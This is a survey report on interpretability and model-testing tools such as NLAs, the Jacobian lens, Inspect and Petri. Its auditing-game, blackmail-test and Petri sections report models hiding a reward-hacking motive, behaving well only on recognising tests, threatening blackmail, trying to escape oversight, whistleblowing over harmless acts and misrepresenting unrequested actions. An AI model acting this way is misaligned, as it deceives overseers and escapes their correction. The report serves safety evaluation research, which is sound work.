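HeadVis consists of a set of web pages, a program that prepares the data and a server for live requests. Anthropic published only the web pages in finished form. In the program and the server, comments specify what each function must return, but the functions that depend on the model are empty. In the README, Anthropic advises users to give these files to Claude Code, its coding agent, and name a model and a dataset. Splitting an attention score into latents requires a trained dictionary, and Anthropic refers people who don't have one to SAELens. The repository has a single commit.

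The release also leaves out some features that Anthropic uses internally. One of them ranks all the attention heads by how much they attend between two chosen tokens. Luger and colleagues used it to find the head that copied the information about Zambia.

Anthropic's data program would probably have been little use outside the company, because the code that extracts attention depends on the model. But if every group has an agent fill in the same empty functions, every group also has to check the result. Neuronpedia has spared most users this work. Five weeks after the release, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for the attention heads of 37 models, with all the data available to download.

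### Putting an activation into words

SAEs and HeadVis both leave the user with evidence to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes the interpretation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study:

1. The model reads a text, and the researchers take one activation $h$ from a middle or late layer.
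2. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt in which $h$ takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. The smaller the error, the higher the verbalizer's reward. Reinforcement learning makes its better descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples.

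Both copies work to reduce one loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Suppose $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4, the share explained is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. The NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

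The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then add a penalty during reinforcement learning to help keep the descriptions readable. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

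The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Readers can easily catch invented details about a text by checking the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

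The researchers therefore tested some descriptions by changing the model's activations. At the end of the couplet's first line, the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

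### A model with a hidden motive

The most demanding test was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about the flaws from made-up documents describing an invented Oxford study. It acted on 47 of the flaws, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed why.

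Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of a model's habits. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders had latents for particular habits like this one, but did not reveal the motive behind them.

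The improvement is large, but the agent still failed more than five times out of six. The set-up may also have helped the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which is the kind an NLA provides. They also trained the NLA on a layer where earlier research had found the motive, and NLAs from a later layer did not reveal it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The agent did well without an NLA when it could search just the pretraining data, which included the made-up documents.

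Anthropic also uses NLAs to estimate how often Claude suspects it is being tested without saying so. The researchers read the NLA's descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and count the response if any description shows suspicion. They counted 26% of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on Claude's website. These figures are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating absolute rates. On a blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

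### Trained NLAs on a personal account

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone ran for a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation means generating about half a million tokens.

Anthropic released the training code and trained NLAs for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. kitft's *NLA Models* lists all four pairs and links to code on the kitft GitHub account. None of the files are on a company account. The kitft account appears to belong to Kit Fraser-Taliente, since kitft announced the paper on LessWrong with Kantamneni and other colleagues. Fraser-Taliente invented the method while in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Another researcher independently developed a closely related method at about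 the same time, and two others had proposed something similar in 2023.

The code has a permissive licence and seems more open to outsiders than HeadVis. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) invite people to submit improvements to the public repository. In late May, though, SourcePulse's *natural_language_autoencoders* showed no changes to the repository for two weeks and no pull requests for a month.

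Neuronpedia runs the two largest NLAs for free, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour per user. It also accepts NLAs from others, and several people have trained small ones. Andy Xu made one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's staff found it surprisingly usable for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce the planned rhyme with it. Caleb DeLeeuw trained experimental NLAs for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory. AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* adapts the kitft code for another small model.

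### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes much less compute. It improves on the logit lens, which reads an early layer's activation as if it were the last layer's. This often fails because early layers can store concepts in different directions from the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the last one.

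The Jacobian is the table of those effects. If raising the first entry of an activation by 0.01 raises the second entry of the final vector by 0.02, the table has a 2 in that place. The effects differ from one prompt to the next, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over about a thousand prompts, over every position $t$ in each, and over every position $t'$ from there to the end:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

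Including later positions matters because a model may hold a concept now and only use it several words later. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that gives each vocabulary entry a score. For a toy example, leave out the normalization and suppose that "spider" is scored by a vector's first entry and "web" by its second. An early layer has the activation (1, 3), and the layers after it swap the two entries, so

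$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens reads the original activation and ranks "web" first, while the J-lens reads (3, 1) and ranks "spider" first, the word the model is heading toward.

The lens is one square matrix per layer. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, so at two bytes per number the whole lens takes up

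$$80 \times 8{,}192^2 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 10.7\ \text{GB}$$

The model needs about 140 GB. Its NLA has 118 billion parameters in two halves, or 236 GB, and covers a single layer. The J-lens can express less than the NLA because it is restricted to concepts that match one token in the vocabulary.

### Changing the word in mind

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that many parts of the model read from one shared store, which the researchers call the J-space. In one experiment, Claude was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answered 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. They also swapped "France" for "China" in four prompts, and the answers about the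 capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match.

The researchers also deleted the most active J-lens directions at every point in a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step problems dropped to near zero. At any moment, the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

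The blackmail test gave the most worrying result for safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in that scenario, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the directions for those words and similar ones were switched off, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognizing the test.

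### Thirty-six lenses in four days

The repository for this method, *jacobian-lens*, contains working code for fitting and applying a lens, example prompts and a notebook, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. It doesn't include fitted lenses, which Neuronpedia supplied. By 10 July, four days after the release, Neuronpedia offered lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. It also asked for contributions, especially for larger models and other model families.

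People could use or rebuild the method without much equipment. About 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens, according to the README. *jspace-lenses* provides a lens, fitted overnight on a laptop, for a small DeepSeek model. The fitting used 40 prompts, at about nine minutes each. *JLence* reimplements the method from its description in a few hundred lines of code, and has run on a Mac with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

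Mistakes can be hard to notice, however. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* took several tries to get the conventions right, such as whether "layer 20" means the residual stream before or after that layer. Four wrong versions gave plausible numbers, and only comparison with a published lens exposed the errors. Neuronpedia's lenses are therefore useful as a check even for people who fit their own.

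The original repository doesn't accept improvements, so they have been published elsewhere. In October Ayonrinde and Lindsey published the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the older lens. Its code is in a separate repository, and someone who finds only the original one from July will get the weaker method.

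### A failed replication and an invited review

In an outside test, a self-described beginner in the field compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small versions of GPT-2, checking how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would output next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. It also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should have been its strength. The tester first fitted the J-lens on only 30 texts, but refitting it on 150 didn't help.

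The test seems careful and is a good reason not to use the J-lens on GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence about modern models. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the larger of the two versions tested has only 355 million parameters. The test also looked at how the lens ranks the model's next word, while Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for finding an unspoken step such as "spider".

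A replication on a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, went better. An interpretability researcher, one of several outside experts Anthropic had asked to comment on the paper,worked with colleagues to reproduce a number of its findings using just 25 prompts. A coding agent did most of the work from the paper alone. Fitting a lens on four prompts for a 397-billion-parameter model took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

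The reviewer found the swapping experiments convincing evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but thought the J-lens was only a rough way to read it. The lens misses concepts that need several tokens and probably adds some that aren't there, so it is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The reviewer was also less sure about the blackmail result, because switching off "fake" and similar directions may partly just stop the model from writing those words, which would affect what it does next.

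A reader replied with a test of the lens on a model that secretly followed hints. In controls where nothing was hidden, the lens did little better than chance, so it wasn't falsely detecting hidden hints. It scored 0.746 at detecting real ones, but a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690, and the gap was too small to meet the standard the reader had set in advance.

### Neurons without a new tool

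In November 2026, Anthropic used the J-lens to read what individual neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Shone and Dunlap announce no tool in the summaries of their two posts. Goodfire's parallel study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came with an atlas in which anyone can look up neurons.

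### Is unmaintained code a bargain?

A company that had to promise years of support might publish less, or later. The J-lens release did a lot of good without such a promise. The core calculation is short, a fitted lens needs as little upkeep as an SAE, and outsiders had dozens of lenses within days. Asking Anthropic to maintain this code would help the field fairly little.

HeadVis is a less favourable case because Anthropic withheld the parts that take the most effort to adapt and test, and Neuronpedia did that work for 37 models. Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia, so it may be indirectly paying for some of the upkeep. The main expense with NLAs is computing, which Anthropic paid for on four models. Those models will become outdated, and few outsiders can afford to train an NLA for a new 70-billion-parameter model.

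Refusing contributions is harder to justify than declining to maintain the code. Reviewing corrections takes time, but Anthropic could hand a repository to someone willing to review them, just as it gave its auditing tool Petri to a nonprofit. It could also add a one-line link from the old lens to the new one.

Anthropic will probably keep developing these methods for its own use. Lindsey wrote in December that the interpretability team now focuses on catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words, and both NLAs and the J-lens suit that purpose. Outsiders will benefit from the improvements only if Anthropic publishes them too.

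## Inspect and Petri: tools for testing how models behave

Anthropic found an outside maintainer for Petri, a tool that tests how models behave. Like other test harnesses, it needs only a model's replies, so it also works on closed models. Petri runs on Inspect, a more general testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

A drawback of testing from outside is that a model gets the same score whether it always behaves well or does so only because it has recognized the test. Testers of closed models also need the developer's permission. The *Inspect Petri* documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool, warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, even though sending such requests is often the purpose of a test.

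### A test in three parts

A test in Inspect, called a task, has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. UK AISI's *Inspect* illustrates them with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a person understands that somebody else can hold a false belief. In one of its stories, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Suppose the question is where Noah will look for it. Noah didn't see the move, so the right answer is the bucket. The task then works like this:

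1. **Dataset.** Each row has an input, here the story and the question, and a target, here "bucket".
2. **Solver.** The example chains three standard steps. The first asks the model to reason step by step, the second collects its answer, and the third has the model criticize that answer and improve it.
3. **Scorer.** Another model compares the final answer with the target. A simple search for the word "bucket" could go wrong, because a model might write "not in the bucket but in the pantry".
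4. **Log.** Inspect saves the results to a file, and a viewer shows each sample in a browser.

A researcher can test a different model by changing only the model's name in the command. The parts are also interchangeable, so a researcher could remove the self-criticism step and rerun the task to see whether the step had helped.

Small differences in the results may mean nothing. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

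$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 0.04, or four percentage points, so a second model that got 84 right would not clearly be better.

Logs matter because a score alone doesn't show whether a model failed because of a broken tool or passed by cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run too many tests for people to read every transcript. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system, built with Inspect, in which language models review the transcripts. UK AISI and Meridian Labs have since made Inspect Scout, a general tool for reviewing transcripts. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, it can search thousands of transcripts for refusals, faulty set-ups or signs that a model knew it was being tested, and researchers can check its findings against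 examples that people have labelled.

### The people behind Inspect

According to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025), JJ Allaire created Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI. Allaire had earlier founded RStudio, whose software many statisticians use. AISI published Inspect in May 2024 under a permissive licence and still maintains it, with version 0.3.271 released on 26 September 2026 (UK AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, 2026).

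Within months, Inspect had more than 50 contributors. UK AISI said they included frontier developers and other governments' safety institutes, but did not name the developers. The total has since passed 240, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which also describes how some organizations use Inspect. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it.

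Other groups publish add-ons for Inspect. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists one from Hugging Face for running tests on its GPUs and one from Redwood Research for experiments on controlling and monitoring AI agents.

Inspect has government backing, many contributors, and users with their own engineers. A companion project, Inspect Evals, has had more trouble. It is a collection of ready-made tests, many of them rewritten from research code that nobody maintains. AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact launched it in November 2024, and Arcadia has managed it under a contract with AISI since January 2025.

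In September 2025 the collection had more than 90 tests, and Arcadia Impact asked on Manifund for $50,000 to keep the work going. It had asked AISI to fund three full-time staff, but the new contract provided £53,000 for three months, enough for 1.2. Arcadia estimated it would have less than two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and review contributions promptly.

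Staff at AISI and CAISI had told Arcadia that they couldn't always trust the tests and had to check them themselves. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example when a model had a badly configured tool or found a way to cheat. One update to a Hugging Face package stopped some tests from working.

Several donors covered the $50,000. Neel Nanda, who had also funded TransformerLens, gave the last $20,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 but thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a large funder. The project kept growing, and AISI now puts the collection at more than 200 tests. Still, two governments were using these tests to assess new models while the maintainers had to raise money from individual donors.

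### One model questions another

A fixed set of questions works well for measuring what a model knows, but is less suitable for testing whether it would deceive its user or resist a shutdown, because that behavior may depend on a long conversation or on what the model finds in a company's files. Researchers used to write scenarios for these tests by hand, including invented emails and working tools.

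Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate most of this work. Its researchers developed it in the company's fellowship programme and in MATS, and The Decoder reported at the launch that it was based on Inspect. An audit involves three models:

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a situation to test. One of the built-in seeds concerns a user in a manic episode.
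2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It invents the user, writes the instructions that the tested model will see, and makes up any tools the scenario needs.
3. The auditor talks to the target, the model under test. If the target uses a tool to open an email, the auditor writes the email.
4. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. The target then sees a conversation in which the failed attempt never happened.
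5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception or flattery. In the current version, it also has to justify each score by citing particular messages.

A researcher can try out an idea with a few minutes of work, but running the models costs money. The current default audit has more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, so the target may write over 5,000 replies, and the auditor and judge write many more. Meridian Labs expects this to take a few hours and warns that the bill will be noticeable.

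### Fourteen models, 111 seeds

In a first study, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 frontier models. The audits produced many kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, attempts to escape oversight and help with harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two others scored above 0.4.

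The seeds are meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a different selection would give different scores, so a score of 0.15 does not mean that Claude misbehaves 15% of the time. Comparing models is more informative, but Anthropic called the results very provisional because 111 scenarios can't cover many unusual cases and the auditors were only current AI models. Sonnet 4.5 also often speculated about whether it was being tested, so its lead may partly reflect better detection of tests.

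The study's most informative experiment looked at whistleblowing. Each target model acted as an agent in a fictional organization and got a routine job, such as summarizing documents, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the files. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest for reporting the wrongdoing, averaging about 0.8. GPT-5 scored about 0.25, and less than 0.05 when its instructions no longer gave it freedom to act on its own. Models also reported less when the organization's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

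Some models tried to report organizations for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. Comparisons between two versions of a scenario seem more reliable than the ranking of models, because a judge that scored everything too harshly would raise the results for both versions and the difference between them would remain.

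### Models that notice the test

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, tried to make the scenarios harder to recognize as tests. Some clues come from the task itself. A seed that tests whether a model will misuse sensitive files has to give the model access to them. Other clues are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool whose answers contradict one another. Anthropic rewrote the seeds to remove avoidable clues and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten.

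Among Claude models, the new seeds reduced the rate at which a model mentioned being in a test by a median of 21.7%, and the classifier reduced it by 37.2%. Using both gave a reduction of 47.3%. If the two worked independently, they would leave about

$$(1 - 0.217) \times (1 - 0.372) \approx 0.49$$

of the original rate, a reduction of 51%. The real figure is close to that, so the two methods probably remove mostly different clues. Even so, about half of the problem remained.

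These figures also include only suspicions that a model puts into words. Anthropic hoped that unspoken suspicion had fallen too but had no concrete evidence of how much. Natural language autoencoders might help to measure the change, but using them requires access to the model's activations.

Making the scenarios more realistic meant that opportunities to misbehave came later and among more ordinary material, and some models missed them. Several models therefore scored lower for taking drastic action on their own initiative, but this may not mean that they had become more cautious.

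The January release also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and Anthropic tested newer models. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, ran every seed on each model being tested. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored the 362 transcripts for each tested model, producing 1,086 sets of scores. Including judges from rival companies was a sensible precaution because Anthropic was comparing its own models with theirs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well and better than the rest. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood out for doing things nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them.

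### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri is good at finding surprising behaviour but less good at measuring how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a second Anthropic tool for measuring frequency. The researcher describes a single behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and can add example conversations. One model analyses the description and generates many scenarios, such as a user who believes in telepathic conversations with a pet. Another model plays out each scenario with the target, and a judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

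For rare behaviours, this rate is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose a model really shows the behaviour in 2% of conversations. The judge catches 90% of those cases but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations. The measured rate is then

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.067$$

or 6.7%, more than three times the true figure, and most of the flagged conversations are harmless. These numbers are invented, but they show why people still need to read the transcripts.

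Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts themselves and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the researchers most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The comparison somewhat favoured these two models, because the researchers had improved their prompts by studying the pair's mistakes. GPT-5 often scored the same transcript differently when asked again.

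They also tested Bloom on Claude models that were each instructed to show one of ten odd habits, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom could tell the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as much in the transcripts.

The results also depended heavily on which model ran the conversations. For one habit, growing more and more cheerful during a conversation, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was only about 1 point with GPT-5 as the tester, compared with about 6 with other testers. A low Bloom score can therefore mean that the tester was bad at drawing out the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish their full settings with any result. They also advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a proof is correct, since the judge may be unable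 to verify either.

### Petri moves to Meridian Labs

In May 2026 Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any AI developer so that the industry would see its results as neutral. This concern was reasonable, because Anthropic had written the scenarios and scoring rules for a test on which its own model came first. Nothing in the published results suggests that Anthropic biased the test in its own favor, but a competitor would have little reason to take its word for that. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, points out that the company gave up direct control of a tool it uses to assess its own models.

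Allaire, the creator of Inspect, founded Meridian Labs. Neither Anthropic's announcement of the transfer nor Petri's documentation names Meridian's funders. Users would want to know if Anthropic or another developer were a major donor, since the purpose of the transfer was independence.

Meridian and AISI's Red Team, which probes models for weaknesses, now develop Petri together. AISI had already tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early copy of Petri before the public release, and had then made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

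Much of this software still depends on Allaire. PyPI lists Inspect and several of Meridian's packages, including Scout, under his account. The arrangement is less fragile than that of TransformerLens, where one person at a time has done most of the maintenance, because Inspect also has AISI's staff and many contributors.

Petri's neutral ownership doesn't make its scores neutral, because its current seeds and scoring rules grew out of Anthropic's, and the documentation's example commands use Claude models as both auditor and judge. Users can replace any of these, and probably should if they are comparing developers.

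Version 3.0 separates the auditor's software from the target's, so researchers can change one without rewriting the other. This made it easier to replace the target with a real product. Meridian Labs' *Dish* describes an add-on that runs audits inside the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). The auditor ordinarily invents the target's instructions and tools, but in Dish the target has the product's real instructions and can open real files, and the auditor plays only the user. The model therefore has fewer invented details to notice, and its behaviour should be closer to what customers get.

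Dish currently includes support for only those three agents, so audits of other systems, such as chatbots or medical assistants, still rely on made-up surroundings. Petri's realism filter can help, but users have to switch it on.

Meridian also offers a version of Bloom that runs on Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, this version turns a description of a behaviour into seeds and scoring rules, then uses Petri's auditor and judge to run the test. Work on the supporting software has continued since the transfer. Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), a package that connects coding agents to Inspect and that Dish depends on, was released on 19 November.

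### Docent and EleutherAI's harness

Outside groups have built similar tools without starting from a frontier developer's code. Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce, helps people understand what AI agents did during a test. UK AISI lists it as a tool for summarizing, grouping and searching transcripts, so it overlaps with Scout. Transluce reports that its systems have helped improve the coding benchmark SWE-bench and that developers used them in aligning Anthropic's Claude 4.

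EleutherAI's evaluation harness is older than Inspect and mainly runs standard academic benchmarks. For many multiple-choice tests, it compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. This works well on open-weight models, but many providers of closed models don't reveal these probabilities. Inspect can instead score the model's written answer, which every provider returns.

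## How much of the shared infrastructure large developers supply

Like Petri, most of these tools have had more than one supplier, so the share that frontier developers supply depends on what one counts.

### The four questions, case by case

| Case | Method | Code | Computing | Upkeep now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, inspired by Anthropic's Garcon | Nanda, then volunteers | Users | Jonah Larson, Bryce Meyer and volunteers |
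| NNsight and NDIF | Northeastern University | Northeastern | US government | Northeastern |
| OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | OpenAI, scaling up a 2013 idea | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody, though SAELens still loads them |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind, with ideas from Anthropic | DeepMind | Google | DeepMind for the files, Decode Research for the loading code |
| Neuronpedia and SAELens | Decode Research | Decode Research | Donors, including Anthropic | Decode Research |
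| circuit-tracer | Anthropic | Anthropic fellows | Mostly Anthropic and Google | Decode Research and outside contributors |
| Anthropic's 2026 research code | Anthropic staff and fellows | Anthropic staff and fellows | Anthropic, and Neuronpedia for most lenses | Nobody, officially |
| Inspect | UK AISI | UK AISI | Users | UK AISI and contributors |
| Petri | Anthropic | Anthropic staff and fellows | Users | Meridian Labs and UK AISI |

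Frontier developers devised the method in five of these nine rows. They also wrote the code in those five, if Anthropic's fellows count as part of Anthropic, and paid for most of the computing in four. They handle maintenance in only one, Gemma Scope, where that mostly means leaving the files online.

These nine cases are a selection, so five of nine is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. The fall from five to one is more informative because every column covers the same tools.

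### Counting releases on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's front page has a larger set of releases. On 14 October 2026 it listed 35, nine of them labelled "Featured". The count below assigns each release to the supplier named beside it. Two entries marked only "Under Peer Review" count as independent. Another lists Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski with no affiliation, and it counts as the work of Anthropic fellows because the two made it for circuit-tracer.

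| Who counts as a large developer | Of 35 releases | Of 9 featured |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 7 (20%) | 5 (56%) |
| The same, plus Alibaba | 8 (23%) | 5 (56%) |
| The same, plus Anthropic fellows | 11 (31%) | 7 (78%) |

Large developers therefore supply less than a third of the releases under any of these rules, but most of the featured releases, which visitors see first. The two featured releases from other groups are SAE Bench and OpenMOSS's attribution graphs with attention. David Chanin alone has five entries, more than the staff of any company.

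An entry can be almost any size, however. One of Chanin's is a single SAE for one layer of one model, while each Gemma Scope covers a whole model family. The second Gemma Scope brought pages for more than 64 million latents, according to Neuronpedia, which is about as many as the entire site had in March 2025. If Decode Research made all 40 million pages it had planned for the first collection, then DeepMind's share of the latents is roughly

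$$\frac{40 + 64}{60 + 64} \approx 84\%$$

before counting whatever others have added since March 2025. By number of releases, DeepMind's share is 2 out of 35, or 6%. The higher figure flatters DeepMind, because many of its latents must overlap. Still, a researcher who opens a random latent on the site will probably land on one of Google's.

SAELens's registry is even harder to count fairly. Makers divide their work into as many releases as they like, so a count of names would partly reflect how they organize their files. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* is one entry on Neuronpedia but four releases in the registry, each with a separate SAE for every layer it covers. DeepMind's first collection has more than 2,000 sets of weights.

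The breakdown is different again for the models Neuronpedia hosts. Of the 40 it listed in October, Google had made 18, Alibaba 12, OpenAI and Meta three each, and DeepSeek one. Only three came from nonprofits, two from Ai2 and one from EleutherAI, so large companies had supplied nearly all the models available to study there. Anthropic had supplied none, although its staff and fellows had made five of the nine featured releases.

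### How to count fellows and mentors

Counting fellows as part of Anthropic raises the company's releases on the page from three to six. The choice is awkward in the case of Hanna and Piotrowski, because Anthropic staff mentored them, but Hanna belonged to the University of Amsterdam and continued improving circuit-tracer with people from other organizations.

It seems right to count fellows as part of Anthropic when asking who paid for the work, since few of them could have done it without the company's support. For maintenance, it makes more sense to count them as independent, because fellowships end and Anthropic doesn't promise that its staff will take over the code.

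Neuronpedia's labels also don't separate the two groups cleanly. Natural language autoencoders appear under "Anthropic", though Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as a fellow.

DeepMind's influence is harder to see because no label identifies the people its staff have helped. Neuronpedia credits one set of transcoders to Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, but Nanda, who now works at DeepMind, was the third author of their paper. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs. Neuronpedia credits the release only to Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, so the count above treats it as independent. But the paper has 15 authors, including Sam Marks of Anthropic, three of the six people who wrote DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 paper, and several people who built Neuronpedia and SAELens.

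Nanda in particular has supported both independent and developer-supplied tools. He created TransformerLens, advised on both Gemma Scope collections, and donated to TransformerLens and Inspect Evals. A count by organization would rightly leave his donations out of DeepMind's total, but they show that "independent" tools can depend on a developer's employees.

### Computing

Few suppliers publish what their training runs cost, and they don't use the same units. On an H100 GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the roughly 6 × 10²² operations behind the first Gemma Scope would take

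$$\frac{6 \times 10^{22}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 42{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

The other figures come from training runs and estimates described in earlier sections.

| Trained component | GPU-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First Gemma Scope collection | 42,000 | Converted from DeepMind's comparison with GPT-3 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 | Anthropic's estimate |
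| Natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B | 576 | Reinforcement learning only |
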